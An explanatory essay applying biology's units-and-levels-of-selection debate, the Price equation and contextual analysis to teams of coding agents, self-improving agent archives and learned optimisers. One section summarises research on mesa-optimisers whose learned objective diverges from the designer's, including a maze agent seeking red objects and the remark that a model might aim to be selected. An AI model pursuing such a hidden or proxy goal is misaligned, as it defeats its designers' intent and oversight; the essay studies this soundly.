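# Level-relative definitions of success and fitness in multi-agent and nested AI systems

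## What success can mean for a part, a group and an inner optimiser

A measure of success is level-relative if its result for the same behaviour can change with the scale or period an investigator uses. In evolutionary biology, for example, a trait can help an animal and harm its herd. Biologists and philosophers have debated such cases for decades under the heading "units and levels of selection", and they disagree over whether these cases involve two processes or only two descriptions of one process. The same problem now arises in AI, because developers run agents in teams, train networks that may carry out their own searches, and derive new versions of an agent from old ones.

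In an invented example, a company uses several coding agents (language models that read, write and run code) to work on its online shop. On Monday it assigns one of them to speed up price look-ups. The agent adds a cache, a store of recent answers, and alters the existing update function to remove a price from the cache when it changes. Its tests pass. A second agent, which cannot see this work, adds a function that changes many prices at once, and its tests pass too. The edits merge without any textual conflict and the shop goes live. But the bulk function writes directly to the database without updating the cache, so an item whose price has fallen from 100 to 80 still sells at 100. The company also keeps an archive of agent versions and makes new versions from old ones. Over the next year, the descendants of Monday's agent keep its caching technique, one of them adds a check for other routes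 into the database, and that line comes to outscore every other in the archive.

Monday's agent succeeded that afternoon by its own tests. The team failed, because the shop it produced overcharges people. The lineage gained over the year, partly because of what went wrong. Someone who makes one of these judgements can accept every event behind the other two.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) uses this real bug to introduce a way of counting failures that two patches cause together but neither causes alone. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the tests that fail with each patch alone, and $F_{AB}$ the tests that fail after the merge, the count is $|F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|$. On tasks constructed for the study around helper functions from Django, a web framework, agents that could not see the other change caused at least one such failure in 105 of 108 runs. On pairs of changes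 that had already been through human review, this happened in 1 of 834 runs. These failures do occur, but nobody knows how common they are before review.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a recent model, Claude Opus 4.8. When two tasks called for incompatible edits to the same code, two agents unaware of each other satisfied both requests in 16% of cases, against 62% for one agent given both requests. When the tasks needed only a shared interface, the figures were 57% and 86%. Each agent generally passed its own tests. Here too the researchers kept only task pairs that a naive merge would break or that neither patch could satisfy alone, so the percentages measure how hard coordination is and are a poor guide to everyday work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which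 tested older models, found a joint success rate of 25%, about half that of a single agent given both tasks.

### Level and horizon

A level is a scale at which one counts units, such as learned patterns in a network, agents, teams or lineages of versions. A part (biologists often say "particle") is a lower-level unit, and a collective is the higher-level unit that parts make up. The horizon is the period over which one measures success.

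In the shop example, the level and the time horizon change together. The first verdict concerns an agent over an afternoon and the last concerns a lineage over a year, so we cannot tell from comparing them which change reversed the answer. Some definitions confound level and horizon in the same way. For example, *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection* (2025) describes multilevel selection (selection acting on units at two or more levels) as a conflict between the short-term reproductive interests of individuals and longer-term effects on groups.

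Investigators who change the measure of success along with the level can create an apparent conflict where none exists. This happened on a small scale to Xia and colleagues, whose first round of grading showed far more interference than there was. They had run each patch alone against only its own task's tests, but the merged code against both sets. A patch that broke the other task's tests by itself therefore passed alone and failed only after the merge. Once they ran the same tests in every condition and discarded the agents' edits to test files, almost all of the apparent conflict between part and collective disappeared from the reviewed changes.

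### Three nested arrangements

The agents in the shop are literally parts of a team. The team consists of them, and what it ships is their combined work.

Versions in a lineage are instead related by descent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a working example, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of versions. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, has the parent rewrite part of its own code, and tests the result on a coding benchmark. Offspring that still run and can still edit code join the archive, even if they score worse than their parents. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, had risen from 20% to 50%. In the lineage that led to the best agent, two versions scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A comparison run that always built on the latest working version did worse.

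*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the concept of an inner optimiser and named it a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below". The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If the trained network also searches, say by predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them, the training process is called the base optimiser and the network the mesa-optimiser. Training selects networks by the base objective, also called the outer objective, and the network selects its outputs by the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the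 mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to find that did well in the training environment.

They caution that whether something is an optimiser depends on its internal workings, and that good results alone do not make it one. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. They also caution that a mesa-optimiser is the trained network itself, not a smaller agent inside it, so the word "inner" is slightly misleading. The network is a product of training, not a part of it, and once training ends its actions no longer depend on the outer objective. Results about parts and collectives may therefore not apply to a mesa-optimiser without further argument.

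### What the word "success" runs together

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example that separates three things people mean by success. A programmer trains an agent in mazes and gives it a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Reward, here and throughout, is the score that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Every door in training is red, so a network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward, and training may produce either. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the red-seeker reliably walks to the red objects. It has achieved its own aim but not the designer's. It has also succeeded in a third sense, because training selected it, and its present behaviour cannot change that.

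An objective is ordinarily what a designer or an agent is trying to bring about. The "base objective" is an objective only in a loose sense, since gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights step by step and need not be trying to do anything. It also doesn't always match the designer's objective. A programmer who rewards an agent for reaching doors may have wanted it to leave the building. Hubinger and colleagues call closing that gap outer alignment, and closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective inner alignment. A model might even aim to be selected, which matters for oversight.

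The same split exists in organisations that involve no machine learning. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) separates a group's performance, how well it does its task, from its fitness, its ability to persist, grow and spread its influence. An excellent group can have low fitness if the structure around it keeps its practices from spreading, and institutional advantages can help a mediocre one thrive. For AI agents, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists gradient descent as the most salient selection pressure today. It adds a second pressure that could grow in importance, which is that developers and users replace agents if they dislike how those agents perform after release. An agent can do well under one pressure and badly under the other. Success in the designer's sense also depends on the level. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) builds on evidence that a team may not be aligned even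 if each agent in it is.

### Selection and fitness

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the general form of natural selection in 1970, in a passage that *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012) reproduces. Individuals in a population vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in what they contribute to later generations. Where these conditions of variation, fitness differences and heritability hold, the make-up of the population should change. These conditions don't require genes or animals. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets them, since its versions differ in their code, better scorers tend to become parents more often, and a child starts from its parent's code. Ordinary gradient descent fits less well. It repeatedly revises one set of weights, with no population of rival networks leaving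 offspring, so the word "selection" applies more loosely.

Lewontin's conditions do not determine the level at which selection occurs. Bourrat, in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, imagines zebras in groups of eight, where each zebra leaves as many offspring as it has stripes and the offspring have the same number of stripes as the parent. The conditions hold for the zebras. They also hold for the groups, because groups that average 2, 4.5 and 6.5 stripes leave enough offspring to fill 2, 4.5 and 6.5 new groups, and the new groups resemble the old ones. They even hold for cells, because a zebra with four offspring in effect leaves four cells for each one of its own. Most biologists would say that selection acts on the individual zebra, but that answer does not follow from the conditions, and Bourrat asks whether it is a fact about zebras or a choice by the observer. In AI,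 the designer can sometimes choose the level. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) presents a system whose basic unit of evolution is a group of agents rather than a single agent.

Fitness is a unit's expected contribution to the later population under a given selection process. The word "expected" carries much of the definition. Bourrat (2015), in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, gives the example of an entity with a 50% chance of no offspring, a 25% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Its fitness is

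$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 = 0.75,$$

although no entity ever has three quarters of an offspring. Philosophers call this the propensity interpretation, because it treats fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of glass. The standard argument for it, which Sober, in *Fitness and the Twins*, lays out, concerns identical twins in the same environment. Lightning kills one before it can reproduce, and the other goes on to have young. They were equally fit and unequally lucky, so fitness cannot be a tally of offspring. A tally would also explain nothing: it would be circular to say that a creature left many offspring because it was fit, if being fit just meant leaving many.

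The simple average, or expected number of offspring, has known counterexamples as a measure of fitness. In *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, Pence and Ramsey argue that three of the most important ones count against this formula but not against the idea that fitness is a propensity. The average is adequate for most of what follows.

Observers can see only what Bourrat calls fitness proxies, such as offspring counts or extinction rates, and not the propensity itself. These proxies are misleading unless they are measured in the same environment and over the same period. For example, having ten young in a generation does not by itself make a mouse fitter than an elephant that has one.

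The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is unusual because the code specifies part of each agent's propensity to reproduce. An agent's chance of becoming a parent in the next round rises roughly with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Two agents with the same score can therefore differ in fitness over one round. Nobody can determine fitness over eighty rounds from this rule alone. The versions whose scores dipped at rounds 4 and 56 had an outstanding descendant, but a single run cannot show whether they had high long-run fitness or, like the surviving twin, good luck. That difficulty is one reason later designers have tried scores based on an agent's descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces this step to the finding that current benchmark results do not always match the potential for future self-improvement.

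### Four questions and three positions

The biological debate has suffered from people answering different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) finds four distinct concerns in it, often confused, and holds that what an author counts as a unit of selection depends heavily on which of them that author puts first. Nested AI systems call for a division of their own. Let the dynamics be the rules by which the system changes from one moment to the next: the agents' code, the training procedure, the rule for choosing parents, the environment. Do the dynamics fix

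- (a) what happens, for instance which versions survive in the archive and when the shop starts to overcharge;
- (b) which unit is fitter over a stated period, such as caching agents against non-caching agents over one month;
- (c) how much of a change is owed to each level, which is the business of the Price equation, an identity that splits up the change in a population's average;
- (d) which level and period ought to count when the company decides whether to keep Monday's agent?

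One can say yes to the first and no to the last, and much of the disagreement is about the two in between. On the one-process view, selection is a single process with one long-run measure of fitness, and the several levels are different ways of describing it. On the distinct-levels view, units at different levels have their own fitnesses, and selection can really push them in opposite directions. On the question-relative view, the right measure of success depends on what the investigator wants to know.

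## How one change in a population is divided between levels

For example, twenty software agents might be split into two groups of ten. Group A has 8 cooperators and 2 defectors, and Group B has 2 cooperators and 8 defectors. Cooperators help everyone in their group but leave fewer copies of themselves by doing so. If $p$ is the cooperators' share of a group, each defector in it leaves $1 + 5p$ copies of itself to the next generation and each cooperator leaves $5p$. Each defector therefore leaves 5 copies in Group A and 2 in Group B, while each cooperator leaves 4 in Group A and 1 in Group B.

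Defectors do better in both groups. Group A's cooperators leave 32 copies and its defectors 10, so the cooperators' share there falls from 0.80 to 0.76. In Group B the counts are 2 and 16, and the share falls from 0.20 to 0.11. Yet 34 of the 60 new agents are cooperators, so their overall share rises from 0.50 to 0.567. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. It arises here because Group A, where most of the cooperators are, produces 42 of the 60 new agents.

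Biologists have two standard methods for calculating how much of that rise of 0.067 is due to selection between groups and how much to selection within them. The two methods give different answers.

### The Price equation

George Price published his equation in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972. Frank (2012) derives it from definitions alone in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Suppose a population consists of types indexed by $i$. Let $q_i$ be the fraction of the population that belongs to type $i$, $z_i$ the value of some trait in that type, and $w_i$ the average number of offspring its members leave. The population averages are $\bar z = \sum q_i z_i$ and $\bar w = \sum q_i w_i$.

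The next generation needs two definitions that are easy to misread. The symbol $q_i'$ is the fraction of the new population that descends from type $i$, whatever those descendants are like, so $q_i' = q_i w_i/\bar w$. And $z_i'$ is the average trait among those descendants. The old average trait is $\sum q_i z_i$ and the new one is $\sum q_i' z_i'$. Halfway between them is the average that the new population would have if all descendants matched their ancestors, which is $\sum q_i' z_i$. Going from the old average to this halfway point adds

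$$\sum z_i\,(q_i' - q_i),$$

which covers changes in how common each type is, with the traits held fixed. Going on to the new average adds

$$\sum (z_i' - z_i)\, q_i',$$

which covers differences between parents and their offspring. Together the two sums make up the whole change in the average trait, written $\Delta \bar z$.

Since $q_i' - q_i = q_i (w_i/\bar w - 1)$, the first sum is a covariance. The covariance of two quantities, written Cov, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. With E for an average over the population and $\Delta z$ for the difference between a parent and its offspring, the equation takes its usual form:

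$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

For the agents, let $z$ be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. Copies are exact, so the second term is zero. The average output is $\bar w = 60/20 = 3$, the average of $wz$ is $34/20 = 1.7$, and the covariance is $1.7 - 3 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. Dividing by 3 gives the observed 0.067.

This is an identity, true of any two populations linked by descent. Critics including Nowak and van Veelen have dismissed it for that reason. Frank agrees that it is a tautology but replies that much useful mathematics consists of writing one quantity in two ways. Still, an identity cannot establish what caused a change, and this split between selection and transmission is one of several. Frank gives another, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z')/\bar w + \mathrm{E}(\Delta z)$. The two splits differ if, for example, some sick animals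 would have passed on a distorted trait but leave no young. The usual split excludes the distortion because no offspring inherited it, while Frank's alternative includes it as a transmission effect that selection then offsets.

### Two levels

Nothing in the derivation says what a type is, so a type can be a group. Write $Z_k$ for the average trait in group $k$ and $W_k$ for the average output of its members. The first term of the equation is now a covariance across groups. The second is no longer zero, because a group's descendants can have a different mix from the group itself even when every member copies exactly. For each group that shift obeys the same equation one level down, $W_k\,\Delta Z_k = \mathrm{Cov}_k(w,z)$, where $\mathrm{Cov}_k$ is the covariance among the members of group $k$. Putting this into the second term gives

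$$\Delta \bar z = \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,Z)}{\bar w}}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Cov}_k(w,z)]}{\bar w}}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

So the apparent faulty transmission at the group level is selection at the individual level. The averages across groups weight each group by its size.

Both terms are easy to work out for the agents. Suppose first that each group had kept its mix. Group A produced 70% of the new agents and Group B 30%, so the overall share would have been $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, a rise of 0.120. That is the between-group term. In fact the mix slipped in both groups and the share came out at 0.567, which makes the within-group term −0.053. (A group's output here is the number of agents it produces, the convention biologists label MLS1. Counting the new groups it founds is MLS2.)

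### Contextual analysis

The rival method came to biology from the social sciences. It begins with a regression, a straight-line fit, of each individual's output on two things at once, its own trait and its group's average trait:

$$w = a + c_1 z + c_2 Z + e.$$

Here $a$ is a constant and $e$ is the residual. The coefficient $c_1$ is the change in $w$ per unit of the individual's own trait when the group's average is held fixed, and $c_2$ is the change in $w$ per unit of the group's average when the individual's trait is held fixed. The agents' rule for copies is $w = 1 - z + 5Z$, so the fit is exact, with $c_1 = -1$, $c_2 = 5$ and $e = 0$.

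If copying is exact, putting this line into the Price equation gives

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{c_1 \mathrm{Var}(z)}{\bar w} + \frac{c_2 \mathrm{Var}(Z)}{\bar w},$$

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Across all twenty agents $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is 0.25, and across the two groups $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ is 0.09. The individual's share of the change is $-0.25/3 = -0.083$ and the group's is $0.45/3 = +0.150$. They add up to 0.067, as before.

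The methods differ by 0.03 because they divide the loss from cooperation differently. Each cooperator reduces its own group's output by one copy, so Group A, which has more cooperators, loses more. Contextual analysis assigns the whole loss to individuals. The Price method assigns to individuals only the part that appears as a difference between members of the same group, and subtracts the rest from Group A's output. Frank sees no conflict between the methods, since contextual analysis is the Price equation extended with a model of fitness. That is right about the algebra, but the two methods still give different answers for how strong group selection was.

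### Six generations

The Price equation covers one step. To extend the calculation to later steps, we must specify the rule for copies and who is grouped with whom. Suppose the agents' rule never changes and the two groups keep reproducing separately, with no limit on size. The table shows the results over six generations, using average numbers of copies because some of the values are fractions.

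| Generation | Cooperators overall | Share of all agents in Group A | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | | |
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.700 | +0.120 | −0.053 |
| 2 | 0.628 | 0.867 | +0.109 | −0.048 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.956 | +0.060 | −0.052 |
| 4 | 0.596 | 0.987 | +0.021 | −0.060 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.996 | +0.005 | −0.070 |
| 6 | 0.454 | 0.999 | +0.001 | −0.079 |

The cooperators' share stays above its starting value for five generations and is below it at the sixth, but it begins to fall from one generation to the next at the fourth. If the run continues, the share approaches zero. Group A soon makes up nearly the whole population, so the between-group term shrinks because there is almost no other group left to outgrow, while defectors keep gaining within Group A.

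Regrouping the agents every generation could change this result, depending on how it is done. Let $F$ be the fraction of the trait's variance that lies between groups, $\mathrm{Var}(Z)/\mathrm{Var}(z)$. The formula for contextual analysis then becomes $\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = (5F - 1)\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$, so cooperators gain whenever $F$ is above 0.2. $F$ starts at 0.36. In the run without regrouping, it stays at 0.36 for one generation, then falls to 0.22 after two and 0.08 after three, which is why the rise in cooperators stops after the third generation.

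Suppose there are many groups of ten, and someone pools all the agents after each generation and reassigns them at random. Chance alone leaves $F$ at about 0.1, and the share of cooperators declines from the first generation, falling from 0.50 to about 0.46. If the new groups instead put similar agents together often enough to hold $F$ at 0.36, the share of cooperators rises every generation and reaches about 0.80 after six. Regrouping therefore helps cooperation only if it also groups similar agents together. In a system of AI agents, whoever writes the rule for assigning agents to teams would determine whether that happens, perhaps without meaning to.

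### Where each method goes wrong

The Price method can attribute change to group selection even when no agent affects any other. *Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat 2024) discusses Sober's example of a population in which each group is uniform in height, taller individuals leave more offspring, and no individual's height affects anyone else. All the variation lies between groups, so the Price method puts all the selection there. In a milder version with the twenty agents, 8 in Group A and 2 in Group B have a faster search routine, which helps only its owner. An agent with the routine leaves 4 copies, and an agent without it leaves 2. The Price method assigns +0.060 of the change to selection between groups, although Group A grew faster only because it had more fast agents. Contextual analysis assigns nothing to the group, which is surely correct. Okasha calls this kind of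 spurious group selection a cross-level by-product.

Contextual analysis has the opposite problem, because it can give a group effect when all groups are equally productive. Suppose each group can leave exactly 30 copies, and the fast routine only helps an agent take a larger share of them, with $w = 3 + 2(z - Z)$. Biologists call this soft selection. No group outproduces another, so the Price method rightly gives a between-group term of zero. But an agent does worse in a group full of fast rivals, so the regression gives $c_2 = -2$ and contextual analysis gives a group effect of −0.060. Goodnight and colleagues accept this result and count soft selection as group selection, because an individual's success depends on the group it is in. I think this stretches the term further than most people would want, since the dependence comes entirely from rivalry inside the group.

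Thies and Watson (2019), in *Identifying causes of social evolution*, argue that both failures arise because each method assumes a different mechanism behind the individual's part of fitness. In their example, a chick that begs more loudly gets more worms but also raises the whole brood's risk of being found by a cat. If the number of worms a chick gets depends only on its own volume, a loud nest receives more worms in total, and contextual analysis is correct. If a fixed supply of worms is divided among the chicks in proportion to their volume, loud and quiet nests receive the same total, and the Price method is correct. Contextual analysis splits fitness into $c_1 z$ and $c_2 Z$, while the Price method splits the same fitness into $c_1(z - Z)$ and $(c_1 + c_2)Z$.

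Even a complete table of traits and outputs therefore cannot show which method to use. In one of their cases, an animal carries two copies of each gene, so the gene copies can be treated as individuals and the pair as their group. Some genes get into more than half of the animal's offspring, which biologists call meiotic drive. With the right numbers, a gene copy's success can depend on its own type alone, as with the private search routine. Contextual analysis again finds no group selection, but this time it is wrong, because the animals carrying the pairs differ in how well they reproduce, and meiotic drive happens inside each pair. The two systems need different methods even though they share the same fitness formula.

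Thies and Watson propose an experiment to decide between the Price method and contextual analysis. The experimenter would block the mechanism through which the group's trait affects the whole group, then check whether an individual's success still depends on the other members of its group. They apply this to water striders, insects whose aggressive males win more matings but drive females away from the patch. Here the experimenter would stop the females from leaving. If a male's success still depended on how aggressive his neighbours were, the males would be competing for a fixed number of females, and the Price method would fit. Otherwise, contextual analysis would fit.

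For the cooperating agents, the test is to switch off the shared benefit and count copies again. If contextual analysis describes the mechanism correctly, a cooperator will leave 0 copies and a defector 1, in either group. If the Price method does, they will leave 0.8 and 1.8 in Group A, and 0.2 and 1.2 in Group B. This experiment is easy to run with software but may be impossible with insects. Thies and Watson acknowledge that a given system may suit neither method, since real competition often falls somewhere between the two. Their test also requires the investigator to know beforehand which mechanism acts on the group as a whole. Given that knowledge, though, a division between levels can be wrong, so choosing one is more than a matter of taste.

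### Bourrat's test of independence

Bourrat doubts that either method isolates a level. He argues that saying selection at two levels can act in opposite directions implies that the levels are in some sense independent. They cannot be fully independent, because a group's properties depend on its members' properties (philosophers call this supervenience). He therefore requires only that the strength of selection on individuals can be changed without thereby changing its strength on groups. To test this, he changes one individual's trait or output and recalculates both strengths.

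Both methods fail. Take one of Group A's eight cooperators, make it a defector, and hold its output at 4 copies. Measure strength as the slope of relative output, $w/\bar w$, against the trait. Within Group A the slope weakens from −0.33 to −0.22, as it should. But Group A's share of cooperators has dropped to 0.7 while its output has stayed at 42, so the slope between groups steepens from 1.33 to 1.60. In contextual analysis, $c_1$ moves from −1 to −0.81 and $c_2$ from 5 to 5.61. Bourrat finds the same failure in a variant that Okasha proposed, which replaces the group's average with the average of an agent's neighbours, on the ground that nobody interacts with itself. (For the original cooperators this variant gives yet another division, +0.108 to the neighbours and −0.042 to the individual.)

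He considers the reply that one could alter several individuals at once so that the changes cancel and the group's average stays the same. He answers that this is a very special requirement and that the smallest possible change should be enough. The reply is stronger than he allows, because such offsetting changes happen whenever members compete for a fixed supply. Moving copies from Group A's cooperators to its defectors, for example, changes selection within the group without changing the group's total.

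His own division starts from what an individual is like in isolation. Let $\alpha$ be the value of its trait when it is alone, and $\gamma$ the difference that being in the group makes, so that $z = \alpha + \gamma$. One might take a cell out of a simple organism, measure its resistance to ultraviolet light, and compare that with its resistance in place. Writing $\omega$ for relative output $w/\bar w$, and assuming exact copying, the change becomes

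$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, \alpha) + \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, \gamma),$$

with the first term for individuals and the second for the group. In his example of two groups of two, lowering one individual's $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 cuts the strength of individual selection from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves that of group selection at 1. A parallel version, which splits output instead of the trait, fails the test.

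The success is less impressive than it looks, because the group term contains only $\omega$ and $\gamma$ and could not have changed under an intervention that changes neither. Bourrat tried two interventions on the older methods but only this one on the trait version. Raising the same individual's output from 2 to 3 instead changes one strength from 0.6 to 0.44 and the other from 1 to 1.33. Bourrat does argue that traits are the right place to intervene because they causally precede fitness, and a reader who accepts this can discount the second result.

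The cooperators are a harder case. If an agent cooperates whether or not others are present, $\gamma$ is zero for everyone, and the trait version assigns the whole +0.067 to individuals, even though cooperators spread only because the groups differ. The version that splits output can reflect this difference, but the result depends on what "alone" means. If isolation removes the shared benefit, a lone cooperator leaves 0 copies and a lone defector 1, and the division matches that of contextual analysis. If a lone cooperator counts as a group of one with $p = 1$, it leaves 5 copies, and the division becomes +0.333 to the individual and −0.267 to the group. Bourrat acknowledges that measuring individuals in isolation is difficult, and in this example the sign of each level's share depends on how isolation is defined.

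### Learning algorithms

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this accounting to machine learning by rewriting the Price equation as $\Delta\bar\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$. Here $\bar\theta$ is the average of a set of parameters, such as an animal's traits or a network's weights. The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance against each parameter, and the metric $\mathbf{M}$ sets how far a given force moves the parameters. In an evolving population, $\mathbf{M}$ is the matrix of variances and covariances among the parameters, so a trait that doesn't vary cannot respond unless it is linked to one that does. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ covers other systematic changes, such as the momentum that some training methods carry over from earlier steps, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise. If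 the population narrows to a single point, the slope becomes the gradient used in ordinary training, and the algorithm's designer chooses the metric. The two-level form applies to methods in which a fast inner loop of learning passes its results to a slow outer loop. If the outer loop discards what the inner loop learned and passes on only better starting points, Frank keeps the one-level equation and includes inner learning only through its effect on performance. He describes the law as a notational partition of change. Its two-level form is the Price division, so using it will attribute by-products of the inner level to the outer level, as described above.

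*Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad* (Warrell, Alesiani and colleagues, 2024) analyses an algorithm that picks a level at random at each step and copies units at that level, whether single candidates, groups or groups of groups. The expected change in a trait is then a sum over levels, each weighted by its chance of being picked. A group's fitness is the total fitness of its members plus a bonus for being alike. Without the bonus, average fitness is not expected to fall at any level. With a large enough bonus, for every level below the highest one that reproduces, there is some population in which average fitness at that level is expected to fall. The proofs assume no mutation and show only that such populations exist, not that they are common. Even a log of which level was copied at every step would not be enough to determine what each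 level contributed, because without the bonus a group's fitness is only the sum of its members' fitness, and the copying of every group could be a by-product of the fitness of the individuals in it.

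## The view that there is one process and one long-run measure of fitness

The philosopher of biology Pierrick Bourrat has defended the one-process view in several works since 2015. He starts from the rule that biologists can compare two fitnesses only in the same environment, and therefore only over the same period. He argues that most apparent conflicts between levels come from breaking this rule, because people tend to measure parts over a short period and collectives over a long one.

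### Same environment, same period

Bourrat points out that the rule against ranking a mouse above an elephant also applies within a species. If one type of elephant lives mostly on good land and another on poor land, the first may leave more young without being any more disposed to do so. Conditions also change over time, so two animals observed over different periods have lived in different environments, even if they lived in the same place.

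He uses this to build a test for whether selection really acts at two levels. The investigator fixes an environment and a period, then finds out which type of individual and which type of collective does better. If individuals of one type do better while collectives of the same type do worse, selection acts at two levels. If the same type does better at both levels, the test is inconclusive, because two processes could be favoring that type.

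His main example is sexual reproduction. In a constant environment, asexual organisms outbreed sexual ones because only half of sexual organisms can bear young. Biologists call this the twofold cost of sex. Yet sexual species tend to go extinct less often, and many biologists regard asexual species as evolutionary dead ends. The philosopher Samir Okasha used reasoning of this kind to argue for two processes, one among organisms that favours asexual reproduction and one among species that favours sex.

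Bourrat objects that this comparison fails his test because the offspring counts cover perhaps one generation, while the extinction rates cover a very long time. He offers two hypotheses that would each explain the data. The first is that asexual reproduction is fitter in stable conditions and sex is fitter in changing ones, and that conditions vary more over long periods than over short ones. In that case, a single process changes direction with the environment. Sexual organisms would do better than asexual ones in unstable conditions, and asexual species would do better than sexual ones in stable conditions. The second hypothesis is that the two levels would disagree even over the same period.

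He prefers the first hypothesis for two reasons. First, a longer period is likely to include more environmental change, so the difference in period could always explain the reversal without a second process. Second, species consist of organisms, so it is hard to see how selection could favour opposite types at the two levels in the same population over the same period.

The point about environmental change shows only that the comparison is inconclusive, which is a weak reason to believe either hypothesis. The point about composition is better, and it needs no assumption about environments. Suppose that in ten million years every asexual species alive today has died out and left no daughter species. Then no asexual organism alive today will have any living descendants, so despite a real early advantage in offspring, the organisms will have done as badly as their species over that period.

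### Supervenience and limits on size

The point about composition has a more general form, which Okasha calls the supervenience argument. It holds that because a collective's properties depend on those of its parts, selection among collectives must depend on selection among parts and cannot have a direction of its own. Bourrat compares this with an argument from the philosophy of mind that if nerve impulses fully explain why someone's hand went up, mentioning the person's decision to raise it adds nothing.

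Okasha accepts that collectives depend on their parts but rejects the conclusion. He argues that selection among collectives must rest on some process among the parts, but that this process need not be selection. For example, a herd might survive because its members keep a good lookout, which is a process among the members but not a difference in how many young they have. He also points out that the fitness of organisms like us does not seem to depend on how many cells we have. Elliott Sober agrees with him.

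Bourrat's 2024 rejoinder depends on measuring fitness over the long run. He defines fitness at any level as the expected asymptotic growth rate in a particular environment, meaning the rate over unlimited time. If a collective can hold at most ten parts and a part has a million living descendants, they must occupy at least 100,000 collectives. One type of part therefore cannot take over the population while the collectives it forms die out. A watchful herd might outlast its rivals for a while without its members having more young, but over the long run, more herds of limited size require more animals.

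This argument needs both the long run and the size limit, as Bourrat acknowledges. He writes that without either one, Okasha's reply would have been valid. He makes an exception for collectives that can grow without limit, such as species, where success at one level can diverge from success at the other.

The exception affects his earlier example. In a footnote to the 2015 paper, he claimed that the argument about sex works equally well if a species' fitness is the number of daughter species it leaves. But the count of organisms and the count of species have to agree only where extinction is complete. Asexual organisms could end the period as one species with a billion members, and sexual organisms as ten species with a million members each. Sex would then win on the count of species but lose on the count of organisms over the same period.

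Mixed groups are a separate problem because every collective in Bourrat's formal example has members of only one type. In the six-generation run of cooperators and defectors, cooperators ended below their starting share, but Group A, which began with more of them, ended with 99.9% of all agents, so the results for individuals and groups were opposite. Adding a size limit would not change this if each group split into smaller groups with the same mix. Bourrat could reply that the run doesn't show selection for cooperative groups, because Group A's descendants were no longer cooperative by the end. That seems fair, but it restricts his test to collectives whose offspring resemble them.

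The argument also depends on how one counts a collective's offspring. In the zebra example of his 2021 book, Bourrat imagines a group of eight whose 16 young each join a different new group of eight. He counts this as two offspring groups, since 16 young would fill two. Suppose a company disbands a team of five agents and copies one of them into ten new teams of five. By the same rule, the old team has left two offspring. Under this rule, a team's success matches the total success of its members by definition. An investigator who counts only new teams with the old line-up would count none.

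### Real levels without separate fitnesses

In 2015 Bourrat called the idea of distinct processes at each level a mirage, although he thought multilevel models were useful tools. In his 2021 book, he defends realism about levels against conventionalism, the view that there is no fact about the level at which selection acts. The two positions are compatible because his realism concerns which units are real, not whether each has a long-run fitness of its own.

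Bourrat begins with Lewontin's conditions, which his zebras meet at several levels at once. He argues that even half-zebras meet them, so if meeting the conditions were enough, a half-zebra would be a unit of selection. He concludes that we can use the conditions to determine whether selection is happening in a population, but learn almost nothing from them about the level at which it acts.

Bourrat's own criterion is that a unit of selection must work as a unit. The philosopher David Hull called something that interacts with its environment as a whole an "interactor". Bourrat finds the term too vague and makes it more exact with an idea from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A property of a collective is aggregative if it is just the sum or average of what the parts would be like separately, and non-aggregative to the extent that it depends on how they interact. The speed of a herd of deer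 is aggregative if the herd is fast only because each deer is fast. Woodlice use less oxygen and resist drying out better in a cluster than they do alone, so the cluster has a claim to be a real level that the herd lacks.

Bourrat then separates two meanings of independence between levels. Strong independence would mean that selection at one level could actually proceed regardless of what happened at the other, and he rejects this because of supervenience. Weak independence means that selection can change in strength at one level without changing at the other. This is the requirement he uses to test the Price method and contextual analysis. It is compatible with supervenience, and his own division of traits is meant to meet it.

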